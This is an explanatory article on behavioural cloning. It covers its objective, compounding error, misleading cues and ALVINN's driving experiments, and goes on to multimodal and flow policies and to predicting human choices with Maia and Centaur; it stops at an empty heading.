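# Behavioural cloning: learning a policy directly from demonstrations, and why it adapts poorly to changed context

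## What is behavioural cloning, and what counts as a change of context?

Behavioural cloning is a method for teaching a machine a task by copying recorded behaviour. Someone who can already do the task performs it while a computer logs each situation and the action that followed. A learning algorithm then fits a rule that maps situations to actions. The method is a type of imitation learning and is also called direct policy estimation; *Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control for General Imitation Learning Losses and Embodiment Transfer* (Chen, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) treats the two as the same. A well-known early example is ALVINN, a neural network that Dean Pomerleau trained in the late 1980s to steer a vehicle from camera images. Behavioural cloning is still heavily used, and *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) calls it a foundational technique for large-scale robot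 control. It is also the usual starting point for vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions.

Programs made this way often work well under the conditions in the recordings but fail when those conditions change. Conditions can change in several ways, and the terms for telling them apart are easiest to learn from an example.

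### A commuter and a closed road

Suppose a woman drives to work every weekday, and a device in her car logs her location, the front camera's view, and whether she turns left, turns right or goes straight on at each junction. After 200 mornings, a program is trained on the log. She nearly always turns left at the junction with Mill Road, so the program learns to turn left there. If the council then closed the bridge on Mill Road, the woman would see the sign, think about where she is going, and take the ring road. The program has only the log to learn from, and the log doesn't record why she turned left.

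Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives formal versions of the terms that follow. In the commuter's case they come to this:

- A *demonstration* is one recorded morning: the sequence of situations and the action she took in each.
- The *state* is the full situation, or everything in it that matters for what happens next: the car's position and speed, the other traffic, the ice on the road, whether the bridge is open.
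- The *observation* is the part of the state that the learner sees. The camera and the satellite receiver supply the view ahead and the position. They leave out most of the ice, and the traffic report that she heard on the radio.
- An *action* is what she does at a decision, here left, right or straight on. A finer recording might log steering angles instead.
- A *policy*, written π, gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and for any one state the probabilities sum to 1. Her own driving habits amount to a policy too, though nobody has written it down.
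- The *dynamics* are the way actions change the state. A left turn puts the car on Mill Road or, with some small probability on an icy day, in the hedge.
- The *reward* is a numerical score of how good a state or action is for the demonstrator, and *cost* is negative reward. For the commute it might be minus one for every minute on the road and minus a very large number for a collision. The log does not contain it.
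- The *horizon*, written H, is the number of decisions in one run of the task. With twelve junctions on the route, H is 12. If the device logs a steering angle ten times a second, a twenty-minute drive has a horizon of 12,000.

States, available actions, dynamics and reward together make up a *decision process*, formally called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there. That property can fail for a learner that has only observations, since two mornings can look identical through the camera but differ in how icy the road is. Writers commonly use s for whatever the learner receives, whether or not it is the full state, and the formulas below do the same.

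### What the algorithm maximises

The first step is to break the demonstrations into single pairs (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on, and to ignore the order in which they came. The second is to choose a form for the policy, usually a neural network whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, θ. The algorithm then looks for the θ under which the recorded actions would have been most probable. If the pairs were independent of one another, the probability of all the recorded actions, given the situations, would be the product of the separate probabilities π(aᵢ | sᵢ). A product of thousands of numbers below one soon becomes too small for a computer to handle accurately, so in practice one takes logarithms, which turn the product into a sum and leave the best θ where it was:

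choose θ to maximise Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

This sum is the whole objective. Consecutive moments of a drive are plainly not independent, as Santana acknowledges, but assuming they are makes the calculation manageable. Training adjusts θ in many small steps, each in the direction that raises the sum for a random handful of pairs. When the action is continuous, such as a steering angle, a common choice of distribution is a bell curve of fixed width centred on the network's output. Maximising the sum is then equivalent to minimising the squared difference between the network's angle and the driver's.

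Suppose that at the Mill Road junction she turned left on 190 of the 200 mornings and went straight on for the other 10, when she was taking her son to nursery first, and that the log looks the same on both kinds of morning. If p is the policy's probability of turning left, the junction contributes 190 log p + 10 log(1 − p) to the sum, which is largest at p = 0.95. So the best possible clone, if it picks actions according to its probabilities, heads towards the nursery about one morning in twenty with no child in the car. Because the log doesn't record her reason for going straight on, the fitted policy represents that choice as random.

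The sum contains a term only for situations that somebody recorded, so the policy's behaviour anywhere else depends on how the network generalises from them. The terms also don't depend on what an action led to. If the policy gives the same probability to what she did in two situations, both add the same amount to the sum, even if a wrong turn would lose ten seconds in one and end in the river in the other.

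Behavioural cloning is appealing because it needs only recorded pairs of situations and actions. It does not need a reward, which helps because much skilled behaviour is hard to specify. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. It also needs no model of the dynamics and no planner to search through possible futures, since in use the program just computes the network's output for the current situation. The demonstrator is not needed once the recordings are complete. The learner does not have to practise either, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, counts as a benefit where practice is costly or unsafe. *Learning Policies for Markov Decision Processes from Data* (2017) describes such a learner, which has no direct access to the system and only samples of the actions that an expert took in various states.

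Behavioural cloning assumes that the demonstrator's action was the right one to copy. That may be true for the mornings in the log, but whether it stays true depends on the *context*. Context here means anything her choice depended on that may differ when the policy is used: her goal, the dynamics, the actions open to her, the surroundings, and the information she had.

### Four situations in which the policy may have to work

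In the mildest case, nothing has changed and the policy only predicts. For example, a dashboard display might predict the woman's next turn while she drives. A wrong prediction doesn't affect what she does, so the next situation still results from her own driving and looks like the ones in the log. This is ordinary supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers and is then used on new examples of the same kind. The average error on recordings held back from training is therefore a fair estimate of the error in use.

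Suppose the program now drives the same route to the same destination, with the bridge open, and takes a bend a little wide. The human driver never did, so no recorded pair starts from that position, and the program's next action is more likely to be wrong than its last. Some first error is hard to avoid. Santana lists limits of the network, gaps in a finite set of recordings, sensor noise and control delays among the possible sources. Although the task is the same, the policy's own actions have changed which states it meets. Spencer and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, trace the problem to this feedback from actions to later inputs, and *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) describes a cloned policy that can "run off the rails" into states from which it cannot recover. This accumulation of errors is usually called compounding error. Because of it, a low error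 on held-back recordings does not guarantee a successful drive, as Gao and colleagues point out about cloning in general.

Problems can also start outside the car. Suppose a shop with a red awning stands on the corner of Mill Road, and the network has come to rely on the awning as its cue to turn left. On the recordings this works as well as reading the street layout, and the objective favours neither. If the shopkeeper then puts up a green awning, the correct turn is still left and the woman would hardly notice the difference, but the policy has lost its cue. If a red awning appears on another corner, the policy turns there. The same thing can happen when the surroundings stay the same but the policy's information changes, for instance because the camera sits lower on a new car. Adding information may help or hurt. Santana suggests adding recent observations to the input to supply what a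 single camera image leaves out, while Park and Levine list among the puzzles of cloning that a longer history can make a policy perform worse. One plausible explanation is that extra inputs bring extra cues, some of them misleading.

The closed bridge is another kind of change, in which the right action itself is different. The road closure removes an option or changes where a left turn leads. Ice on the hill would change the dynamics, so that braking where she usually does would be too late. If she has a hospital appointment, her goal is different, and the familiar left turn takes her the wrong way even though the streets are the same. In all of these cases, copying her ordinary behaviour perfectly would be a mistake. The right action can also change because the learner's body differs from the demonstrator's. Chen and colleagues study learners whose abilities differ from the demonstrator's,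 using the example of imitating a slower robot that can walk over barriers. A robot that cannot climb can't follow the recorded path where it crosses a barrier, however accurately it has learned that path.

One can tell a misleading cue from a change in the right action by asking what the woman herself would do on the new morning. A green awning would not change what she does, so an accurate description of her habits would still be enough to drive by. If a bridge were closed, she would do something different, which may not appear in the log.

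### Why "fails to generalise" is too coarse

People say that a cloned policy "fails to generalise" whether it drifts off its route, is misled by a cue, or faces a situation where the right action has changed. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* gives the example of a robot that learns to cross a city by copying an expert's turns, and can fail at intersections that the expert never visited. The robot may reach such an intersection because it missed an earlier turn, or because somebody gave it a new destination. Having the expert say what she would do from there to reach the old destination would help a robot that missed a turn, but not one with a new destination.

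The remedies differ just as much in the commuter's case. Recordings of how to get back from a bad position would help with the wide bend. Recordings in which the awning varies but the turn stays the same would help with the awning. Another thousand ordinary mornings would add about 950 left turns, which would not help with the closed bridge.

The technical term *covariate shift* is only slightly more exact. It means a difference between the situations seen in training and those met in use. It covers both the wide bend, where the policy itself caused the difference, and the changed awning, where a shopkeeper did. It does not cover the hospital appointment, where every input can look just as it did in training while the correct output is different. Gao and colleagues instead sort the changes a robot may face into new tasks, new environments and new bodies. Their "environment" category includes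 both changes in appearance, such as the awning, and changes in dynamics, such as ice. They recommend testing these separately because robustness to visual changes does not imply robustness to changed dynamics.

These boundaries also depend on what the policy receives as input. Many current systems learn π(a | h, g), where h is the recent history and g is a description of the task, such as a written instruction. If the log held trips to forty destinations, with the destination as an input, the hospital might be just another value of a familiar input. The policy would still have to generalise from forty destinations to a forty-first, which it may do well or badly, but it could at least respond to the goal. It still could not respond to anything that nobody recorded, such as the boy in the back seat.

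The main alternative to cloning is *inverse reinforcement learning*, also called inverse optimal control. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. For the commuter, it would try to infer that she wants to reach the office quickly and safely. On the morning when the bridge is closed, a planner would then use that goal to work out that she should take the ring road.

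## How did ALVINN learn to steer, and where did it go wrong?

Pomerleau developed ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) at Carnegie Mellon University and described it in a series of papers between 1988 and 1992. It steered the Navlab, a modified Chevrolet van that carried a camera, a laser rangefinder and several computers. ALVINN is still useful to study because Pomerleau ran into most of the problems that the commuter's program would have and recorded how he tried to solve each one.

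### The 1988 version and its simulated roads

A neural network of this type consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit has an activation, a number that depends on a weighted sum of the activations in the layer below. Training adjusts the weights. The network Pomerleau presented in *ALVINN* in 1988 had 1,217 inputs in its bottom layer: 960 held a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, 256 held a coarser image from the rangefinder, and one indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings a moment earlier. The middle layer had 29 "hidden" units, which fed 45 output units representing steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The van took the direction whose unit had the highest activation.

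Pomerleau thought the network needed to train on images of roads in many conditions, and that photographing enough of them would be difficult, so he wrote a program to draw them. According to a longer report of the same title, Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989), the program had nearly 200 adjustable settings, including the road's width and curvature, the shadows, and the van's position relative to the centre of the road. He generated 1,200 scenes and trained the network on the full set 40 times. On new simulated scenes, the network came within two units of the correct direction about 90% of the time.

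The network also drove the Navlab on a real road, a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, at half a metre per second according to the 1988 paper. Two years later, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau reported a top speed of 3.5 mph on the same path with the same training method, in snow, rain, sun and cloud.

None of this training involved a human driver, so strictly speaking the 1988 network did not clone anyone's behaviour. Because the position of each road's centre was known, the simulator could compute the correct steering for every scene, even those with the van well off to one side.

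Training on simulated roads had practical drawbacks. Drawing the scenes took about six hours of computing, and training took another 45 minutes. Pomerleau reports in his 1991 article *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a network trained on gently curving simulated roads went wrong at a sharp real curve. At a fork, the network could favour two very different directions at once, and the steering swung between them. Drawing realistic multi-lane roads or open country would have needed a far more complicated simulator.

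### The 1990 version and its human driver

For the 1990 version, Pomerleau dropped the simulator and trained the network to imitate a person. He also shrank the network from more than 36,000 connections to about 5,000. It still took a 30 by 32 image as input, but from only one sensor, and had 5 hidden units and 30 steering outputs.

The way the van read its steering direction from the outputs also changed. The network was trained to produce a "hill" of activation centred on the correct direction. The 1991 article gives the target for each unit as exp(−d²/10), where d is the unit's distance, in units, from the correct direction. If the correct direction lies halfway between units 17 and 18, the target is 0.98 for both of them, 0.80 for units 16 and 19, and 0.54 for units 15 and 20. To steer, the program found the most active unit and took the centre of mass of the hill around it, which is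 17.5 in this example. The van could therefore steer in directions between those represented by individual units. The hill also made learning easier, because a slightly different view of the road required only a slightly different output.

Pomerleau saw two problems with training on nothing but the camera images and the driver's steering:

- A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the network never sees how to get back there from the edge. This is the problem of the commuter's wide bend. (A later section covers the theory of why such errors grow.)
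- A long straight stretch near the end of training supplies a run of almost identical images, all labelled "straight ahead". The network then forgets what it had learned about curves.

Pomerleau's doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), explains why he decided against having the driver swerve on purpose to address the recovery problem. Somebody would have to switch the learning off each time the van left the centre and on again as it came back, or the network would learn to swerve off the road as well. The driver would also have to swerve in many different circumstances, which would take a long time and be dangerous in traffic.

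He had the computer make the off-centre images instead. He called the procedure training "on the fly", and in the 1990 version it repeated the following cycle while a person drove:

1. The camera takes an image, and the computer reduces it to 30 by 32 pixels.
2. The computer makes 14 altered copies, which show the road as it would look if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side and pointing up to 6 degrees away from its real heading. It does this by working out where each pixel falls on the ground, assuming that the ground is flat, and where that spot would appear from the new position.
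3. Each copy gets a corrected steering label.
4. The 15 examples go into a store of 200 and push out 15 old ones. Each newcomer replaces an example with a similar steering direction, so on a straight road the new straight examples replace old straight ones and the curves stay in.
5. The training algorithm, back-propagation, works out how the error depends on each weight and adjusts the weights after one pass over all 200 examples.

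ALVINN needed about 50 training cycles to learn to steer, which took around five minutes with a person driving at about 4 mph. The network therefore learned from roughly 50 real images and 700 altered ones.

The corrected label in step 3 came from a simple model of how people steer. The model assumes that the driver is heading for a target point a fixed distance l ahead, and that from the altered position she would head for the same point. In the thesis, the radius r of the new steering arc is

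r = (l² + d²) / 2d, with d = cos θ · (dₚ + s + l tan θ)

Here s is the sideways shift, θ is the rotation, and dₚ is how far from the target the van would end up if it drove straight on from its real position. d is the same distance for the altered position. If the driver is going straight (dₚ = 0) with a target 10 metres ahead, and the image is shifted by 1 metre without rotation, then d is 1 and r is 101/2, so the label for the altered image is an arc with a radius of about 50 metres back towards the middle.

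Pomerleau used his knowledge of cameras and steering to generate both the image and the steering label for 14 of every 15 examples, rather than recording them directly. The method worked on so many kinds of road because it needed no knowledge of what a road looks like, but it did need a formula for the right correction. Such a formula exists for steering, but nobody could write one down for many other skills.

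### How well it drove

In his thesis, Pomerleau tested these additions directly. He trained three networks on a 150-metre stretch of path that ended in a long right turn, then let each drive another 100 metres at 4 mph. The network trained only on plain camera images soon drove off the right side. The second network, which also had shifted and rotated images but no store of old examples, stayed on the path. It drove an average of 28.9 cm to the right of the centre, with a standard deviation of 62.7 cm. With both additions, the average offset fell to 2.7 cm and the standard deviation to 14.8 cm.

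Pomerleau attributed the first network's failure to the right turn at the end of its training, an example of the forgetting problem. He did not test a network with the store but without the altered images, so the experiment shows that the two remedies together worked very well, but not how much of the failure came from missing examples of recovery.

In another test, he compared the network with its human trainer. He marked the centre of the path in faint paint, had the van drip water as it drove, and measured how far the trail was from the marks. The network was off by 6.9 cm on average and the person by 5.7 cm.

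By 1990 ALVINN could process 25 images a second and drive at 20 mph, the Navlab's top speed. Pomerleau had trained networks for a dirt road, a paved bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway, and they drove for up to half a mile, until they reached a dead end or a difficult intersection. By the time of his thesis, ALVINN was driving a faster vehicle at up to 55 mph. Its longest run was 21.2 miles on a public highway with other traffic, which he reported as a world distance record for autonomous driving.

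| | 1988 paper | 1990 paper | 1992 thesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden units | 29 | 5 | 4 |
| Steering outputs | 45 | 30 | 30 |
| Training images | 1,200 simulated scenes | live, with altered copies | live, with altered copies |
| Largest sideways shift | not applicable | 1.25 m | 0.6 m |
| Training cycles | 40 passes over all scenes | about 50 | about 100 |
| Top speed | about 1 mph | 20 mph | 55 mph |

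### A ditch, a patch of grass and a covering of snow

In the best-known failure, described in the 1990 paper, Pomerleau trained a network on a poorly defined dirt road with a distinct ditch along its right side. The network learned to drive in that direction without trouble, but when he turned the van round, it swerved from one side of the road to the other. He examined the hidden units and found that they responded strongly to the position of the ditch, which was now on the left, and only weakly to the road, which looked much like the ground beside it. The weak response to the road kept the van from leaving it but was not enough to keep the van steady.

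The ditch had been a reliable guide to steering throughout training. Pomerleau concluded that his networks tended to use any image feature that consistently went with the right direction. Sometimes these features still worked when conditions changed. For example, a network trained on the campus bicycle path could drive that path in the opposite direction at up to 10 mph.

A network trained on a highway had a similar problem with grass. Its training stretch, under two miles long, had grass all along the left side, and the size of the dark patch the grass made in the corner of the image was a good measure of how far left the van was. When a guardrail replaced the grass, the steering error more than doubled. On the road, the network steered the van for about four miles, until the van reached a bridge with concrete barriers and swerved so sharply that the safety driver took over.

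Pomerleau gives a good reason to doubt that more driving would fix this. Bridges are rare, so over many miles the grass remains a reliable cue, and a network gets a lower total error by using it and doing badly on the few bridges. He tried adding random noise to every pixel, but this made the steering worse because it blurred the thin lane markings and left the big patch of grass as the clearest thing in the image. He succeeded by adding one solid patch to most training images, or recolouring one that was already there, usually near the upper corners, where guardrails and passing cars appear. The network then learned to rely on the painted line at the left of the lane. This network made the 21.2-mile run, which ended when the road changed width.

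The altered copies could introduce misleading cues. Shifting an image leaves a strip along one edge that the camera did not capture, and Pomerleau's first method of filling it smeared the lane markings sideways. The length of the smear correlated closely with the correct steering, so the network learned to use it and then drove poorly on real images, which have no smears. A more realistic filling method cut the steering error by 37% on 100 test images.

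Snow reversed a brightness cue. The program fed the network images in which bluer things looked brighter, so a paved road normally appeared brighter than its surroundings, but darker than snow. Networks trained only with snow or only without it could not drive in the other condition. Pomerleau got a single network to handle both by training it on a mix of images from the two conditions.

### Choosing between networks, and choosing a turn

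Pomerleau mostly trained separate networks for different kinds of road, such as one-lane and two-lane roads. These learned faster and drove better than a single network trained to handle everything, but the system then needed a way to choose which network should steer. In 1990 he used a hand-written rule to combine a road-following network with an obstacle-avoidance network. The road-following network steered unless the obstacle-avoidance network output a sharp turn.

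A separate program tracked the van's position on a map and used rules to choose the network for each road type, such as the two-lane network on a two-lane highway. It also decided which way to turn at intersections and where to stop. With its help, ALVINN drove half a mile through a suburban neighbourhood, crossing three intersections, to a preset destination. The networks had learned how to stay on a street but not where the van was going. If ALVINN had been driving the commuter to work, the map program could have handled a change of destination without any change to the networks.

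Such rules need a detailed description of the surroundings, which is often hard to get. The thesis therefore also develops ways to estimate how reliable each network is on the current image, so that a program could give more weight to the reliable ones or detect when to train a new one. One method uses the appearance of the network's output. *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (Pomerleau, 1992) describes another, which tries to rebuild the camera image from the activations of the network's few hidden units. During training, these units learn to encode features of the training roads, such as the position of the edges and lane markings. If the rebuilt image closely matches the real one, the road is probably of a familiar kind and the network is likely to steer well. Pomerleau reported that this method estimated the reliability of driving networks well. However, it measures only whether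 the scene looks familiar, so it would not detect a change of goal such as the commuter's hospital appointment.

### Clones of pilots

While Pomerleau was finishing his thesis, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992), in *Learning to Fly*, logged pilots' actions in a flight simulator and used the log to produce an autopilot. According to Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times, from take-off through two turns to landing, which produced about 90,000 recorded events. The learning program built decision trees rather than a neural network. These are nested if-then rules, such as one that pulls the stick back during take-off until the nose has risen far enough. Each pilot's autopilot had a separate tree for each of the four controls in each of the seven stages of the flight.

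The clones could fly the whole plan, and more smoothly than the people they had learned from, because the program removed branches that reflected only occasional slips. But the researchers had divided the flight into stages themselves, and hand-written code switched from one stage to the next, so the knowledge of what to do next came from outside the clone, as it had with ALVINN's map.

Bain and Sammut call these early clones brittle. A clone might not cope with a different starting condition or a disturbance, and it "can fail entirely" in a situation outside the range of its training data. Training with some noise helped a little. Bain and Sammut attribute the brittleness to the rules, which connect situations directly to actions without specifying what the actions are for, so the clone cannot choose another way to reach the same goal.

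Their remedy was to learn the goals separately from the actions that achieve them. *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly* (2003) describes a later system of this type, which learned both the settings a pilot aims for in each manoeuvre and how to control the aircraft to reach them. It flew in simulated turbulence and could reuse its manoeuvres on a flight path that also included new manoeuvres.

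## Why do cloned policies predict well in familiar conditions?

ALVINN and the autopilots copied from pilots worked well until something changed. Much of that success comes from a general property of the objective in the first section, the sum of log π(aᵢ | sᵢ). The policy that maximises this sum gives every action the same probability that the demonstrator does if there is enough data, the new situations come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, and the model is flexible enough to represent the demonstrator's probabilities.

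### Why the fit recovers the demonstrator's probabilities

Take a single situation s, and let p(a | s) be the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in it. Over a great many recordings of s, the average contribution to the sum is

Σₐ p(a | s) log π(a | s) = −H(p) − KL(p ‖ π)

H(p) is the entropy of the demonstrator's choices, which measures how unpredictable they are and does not depend on the policy. KL(p ‖ π) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₐ p log(p/π), which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. The average is therefore highest when π equals p. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) state that, with unlimited data, maximising the likelihood amounts to minimising this divergence, averaged over the situations in the demonstrations.

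At the Mill Road junction, the commuter turns left with probability 0.95. A policy that also gives the left turn 0.95 scores −0.199 per morning on average. A policy that gives it 0.99 scores −0.240, because it loses so much on the nursery mornings. A policy that gives each direction 0.5 scores −0.693.

Two hundred mornings are enough to estimate that 0.95 with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. For a junction she passes twice a year, the log alone has too little data for a useful estimate, so the policy has to generalise from other junctions. Rare situations also contribute little to the average training loss, so a model too simple to fit every situation will mostly fit the common ones.

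The derivation does not depend on why the demonstrator acts as she does. Suppose the ring road is two minutes faster, but she prefers Mill Road because it runs along the river. A route planner that computed the fastest route would be wrong every ordinary morning, while the fitted policy would predict the left turn. Someone could add the river to the planner's reward, but they would first have to think of it. The policy also learns her mistakes, so if she always brakes too late at a certain bend, it learns to do the same, which helps it predict her even though it is bad driving.

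Even a perfect fit can't predict everything. If nothing in the log distinguishes nursery mornings from others, no program can exceed 95% accuracy at this junction, and always predicting a left turn is enough to reach it. Whether an accuracy is good therefore depends on how predictable the person is from the information in the log.

### When two good actions average into a bad one

The third condition, a flexible enough model, often fails when the action is a continuous number. Suppose there is a tree straight ahead, and half the drivers steer 20 degrees to the left of it (−20) and half 20 degrees to the right (+20). If the policy outputs a single angle a, its average squared error is

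½(a + 20)² + ½(a − 20)² = a² + 400

The error is lowest at a = 0, where it is 400. Both good actions have an error of 800, so training produces the angle that hits the tree. If 60% of the drivers went left, the fitted angle would be −4 degrees, which probably still hits it. Datres and colleagues give a similar example for robot arms. An arm can often put its hand in the same place with quite different sets of joint angles, but the average of two such sets may put the hand somewhere else.

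Minimising squared error is equivalent to fitting a bell curve of fixed width, which has only one peak. The remedy is to use a distribution that can have several peaks.

The simplest method is to divide the steering range into bins, say 5 degrees wide, and have the network output a probability for each bin. It can then give half the probability to −20 degrees, half to +20 and none to the bins between. Bins reduce precision, and the number of possible actions grows quickly with the number of joints. A robot arm with seven joints and 20 bins per joint has 1.28 billion possible actions. A model can avoid listing them all by predicting one joint at a time, given the values chosen for the earlier ones. A mixture model keeps the action continuous and adds several bell curves, each with its own centre, width and weight. Two curves are enough for the tree example, but in general someone has to choose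 how many to use.

Other policies take a hidden code as an extra input. During training, a second network receives the demonstrated action and sets the code, so the code can indicate "left" or "right". In use, the program draws the code at random. The code must carry one bit of information to distinguish two equally common options. However, training usually includes a penalty, with weight β, that keeps the codes close to the random ones. Datres and colleagues prove that, for a widely used penalty, the upper limit on the information in the code is proportional to 1/β. If β is too high, the code can't distinguish the options and the policy averages them again.

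### How diffusion and flow policies work

Many recent robot policies start from random noise and turn it into an action step by step. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, describe the version known as a flow policy. During training, the program takes a demonstrated action a and a random number z and mixes them:

I = ta + (1 − t)z, with t between 0 and 1

The network receives the observation, the mixed point I and the value of t. It learns to output a − z, the direction from the noise to the action, by minimising squared error. To choose an action, the program draws a fresh z and follows the network's directions in small steps from t = 0 to t = 1. The final point is the action.

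Squared error still produces an average, but only of the directions at one particular point. At t = 0, the point does not show which way the driver steered, so the best output leads towards the middle. At t = 0.9, a point near +18 almost certainly came from a driver who steered right, so the output leads on to +20. The path ends at +20 if z is slightly right of centre and at −20 if it is slightly left. *MARS Policy* (2026) accordingly attributes the ability to represent several actions to the random start. Diffusion policies work similarly, using a network that learns to remove noise from a corrupted action in stages. Both forms are now common in vision-language-action models. For example, π₀, described in *Beyond Noise Steering* (2026), attaches a flow policy to a network already trained on images and text.

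This method also has limits. Two starting points on either side of zero, however close together, should end up 40 degrees apart, so the network's output must change very steeply there. Datres and colleagues prove that a smooth network cannot give much probability to many well-separated options, and that some of its outputs may land in between. For example, suppose z comes from a standard bell curve and the final angle can change by at most 100 degrees per unit of z. Then the final angle will be between −20 and +20 degrees in about 16% of the drives.

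Policies can also have difficulty choosing one option and keeping to it. *MOSS* (2026) observes that in existing generative policies the random draw largely determines which behaviour the robot carries out. A person who starts going left round an obstacle keeps going left. But *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2023) points out that a policy that makes a new draw at every moment could switch between the sides until it hits the obstacle. ALVINN's swings at forks were a version of this problem. Predicting several actions at once helps, as the next section discusses.

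Block and colleagues also prove that a generative clone can match the demonstrator's distribution of behaviour at each time step, even when the demonstrator's choices are very complex. The proof requires an accurate generative model and low-level controllers that hold the robot close to its intended path.

### How much the generative form contributes

Pan and colleagues used 28 common robot-learning benchmarks to test whether diffusion and flow policies succeed because they can represent several good actions, as researchers have often claimed. They compared flow with plain regression, in which a policy outputs one action and trains on squared error. They gave both the same networks because they suspected that earlier comparisons had given the generative policies better ones. The two did about equally well on most benchmarks, and the choice of network mattered far more than the choice between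 them. Flow was ahead by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks, which needed high precision, such as inserting one part into another.

They also fine-tuned π₀ in both ways on LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent on four groups of these tasks. The last row shows results for a third policy, which Pan and colleagues designed.

| | Object | Goal | Spatial | LIBERO 10 |
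| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regression, squared error | 92.6 | 94.6 | 97.2 | 78.0 |
| Flow | 97.4 | 95.0 | 95.8 | 81.6 |
| Two-pass policy | 95.8 | 95.2 | 97.6 | 82.2 |

The two-pass policy first predicts an action, then takes 0.9 times that action as an extra input and predicts again. During training, the second pass instead receives a mixture of the correct action and noise. Both passes are trained with squared error, and the policy doesn't sample randomly when it runs, so it always gives the same action for the same observation. Because it matched flow on most tasks, Pan and colleagues conclude that flow's advantage comes from combining repeated correction with noise in training, and that fitting the whole distribution of actions contributes least.

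Two further tests support them. The first replaced the flow policy's random action with the average of 64 random actions. In the example of the drivers and the tree, averaging would cause a crash. Here, success fell only from 80% to 76% on Tool-Hang, a precise insertion task, and from 97% to 95% on Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block that it can approach from either side. The policies had evidently not learned two clearly separate options.

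The second test used new demonstrations recorded from a policy with no randomness, so each observation had only one correct action. Flow still beat regression, by 72% to 64%, but its lead was 8 points, compared with 20 on the original human demonstrations (78% to 58%). Variation between human demonstrations may explain a good part of the original gap, although the new data also differed in coming from a machine.

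Pan and colleagues suggest that averaging does so little damage in these benchmarks because each observation contains many numbers. Two demonstrations therefore rarely start from the same observation, and a policy can tie "left" and "right" to small differences between them. In a simulated kitchen, regression completed the subtasks in about as many different orders as flow did. Datres and colleagues later found, similarly, that standard simulation benchmarks contain few observations with several distinct actions, and that regression remained competitive on them. Their own navigation simulations and a physical robot task did contain distinct options, and the results supported the theory about when a policy loses them. Averaging is therefore a real problem when the learner can't distinguish the cases, but popular benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting it.

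### Predicting a driver's next turn

When there are only a few possible actions, averaging isn't a problem and even a table of counts can predict well. Krumm (2008), in *A Markov Model for Driver Turn Prediction*, built such a table for each of 100 drivers. For every sequence of road segments a driver had just covered, the program counted how often each segment came next and divided by the total. These proportions are the probabilities that maximise the likelihood, as with the commuter's left turns.

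Satellite receivers on the volunteers' dashboards recorded each driver for about 12 days on average. Road segments ended at an intersection, a dead end or a change of street name, and averaged 237.5 metres in length. Krumm held back one trip at a time, built the table from the driver's other trips, and predicted the route of the missing one.

With the last ten segments as input, the most probable next segment was correct slightly more than 90% of the time. Random guessing would be right about half the time if the direction of travel were known. Some predictions were trivial because about 28% of segment ends led to only one other segment. Accuracy fell to about 76% for the third segment ahead and 50% for the tenth, roughly 2.4 kilometres away. A random guess at the tenth would be right less than once in a thousand tries.

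The table has no entry for a destination, so this accuracy comes entirely from repetition. It is also personal. Adding the other 99 drivers' trips gave the program more sequences to match, yet slightly reduced its accuracy. Time of day made almost no difference. Krumm notes that drivers sometimes change their habits and that a program of this kind should recognise this and adapt quickly, but he did not test it. (A later section compares habit-based and goal-based predictions on taxi routes.)

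### Predicting chess moves, including bad ones

In chess, a clone can be compared directly with something close to an ideal planner, because chess programs now play far better than people. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) took the type of neural network behind the strong program AlphaZero and trained it to predict the moves people played against each other on the website Lichess. Strong programs normally search through many possible continuations before they move, but the trained network, called Maia, predicts the move without searching.

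Maia has nine versions, trained for players rated from 1100 to 1900, and each was most accurate for players near its own level. At best, Maia predicted slightly more than half of the moves. That is far below Krumm's 90%, but a chess position often allows 30 or more legal moves, and players of equal strength choose different ones. Programs built to win predicted human moves much less accurately, even though they chose better moves. A clone also learns the errors typical of a player rated 1100, which a model of good play leaves out.

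Maia-2, a 2024 successor, replaces the nine versions with one network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. Skill level is then part of the observation, just as a destination could be part of the commuter's log.

### Centaur and human choices in experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, applied the same objective to a much wider range of decisions. They collected 160 psychology experiments with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices, and wrote out each participant's session as text. They then created Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict only the words in these transcripts that stood for participants' choices. Centaur is therefore a cloned policy. Its observation is the text of the experiment so far, including the instructions and the participant's earlier choices,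 and its action is the next choice.

Binz and colleagues kept 10% of the participants out of the training data. They measured accuracy by the average negative log-likelihood, the mean of −log π over the choices people made. Lower is better, and an even guess between two options scores 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and a collection of specialised psychological models 0.56. The geometric average of the probability given to the actual choice was about 64% for Centaur and about 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in every experiment but one.

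### Tests on altered tasks

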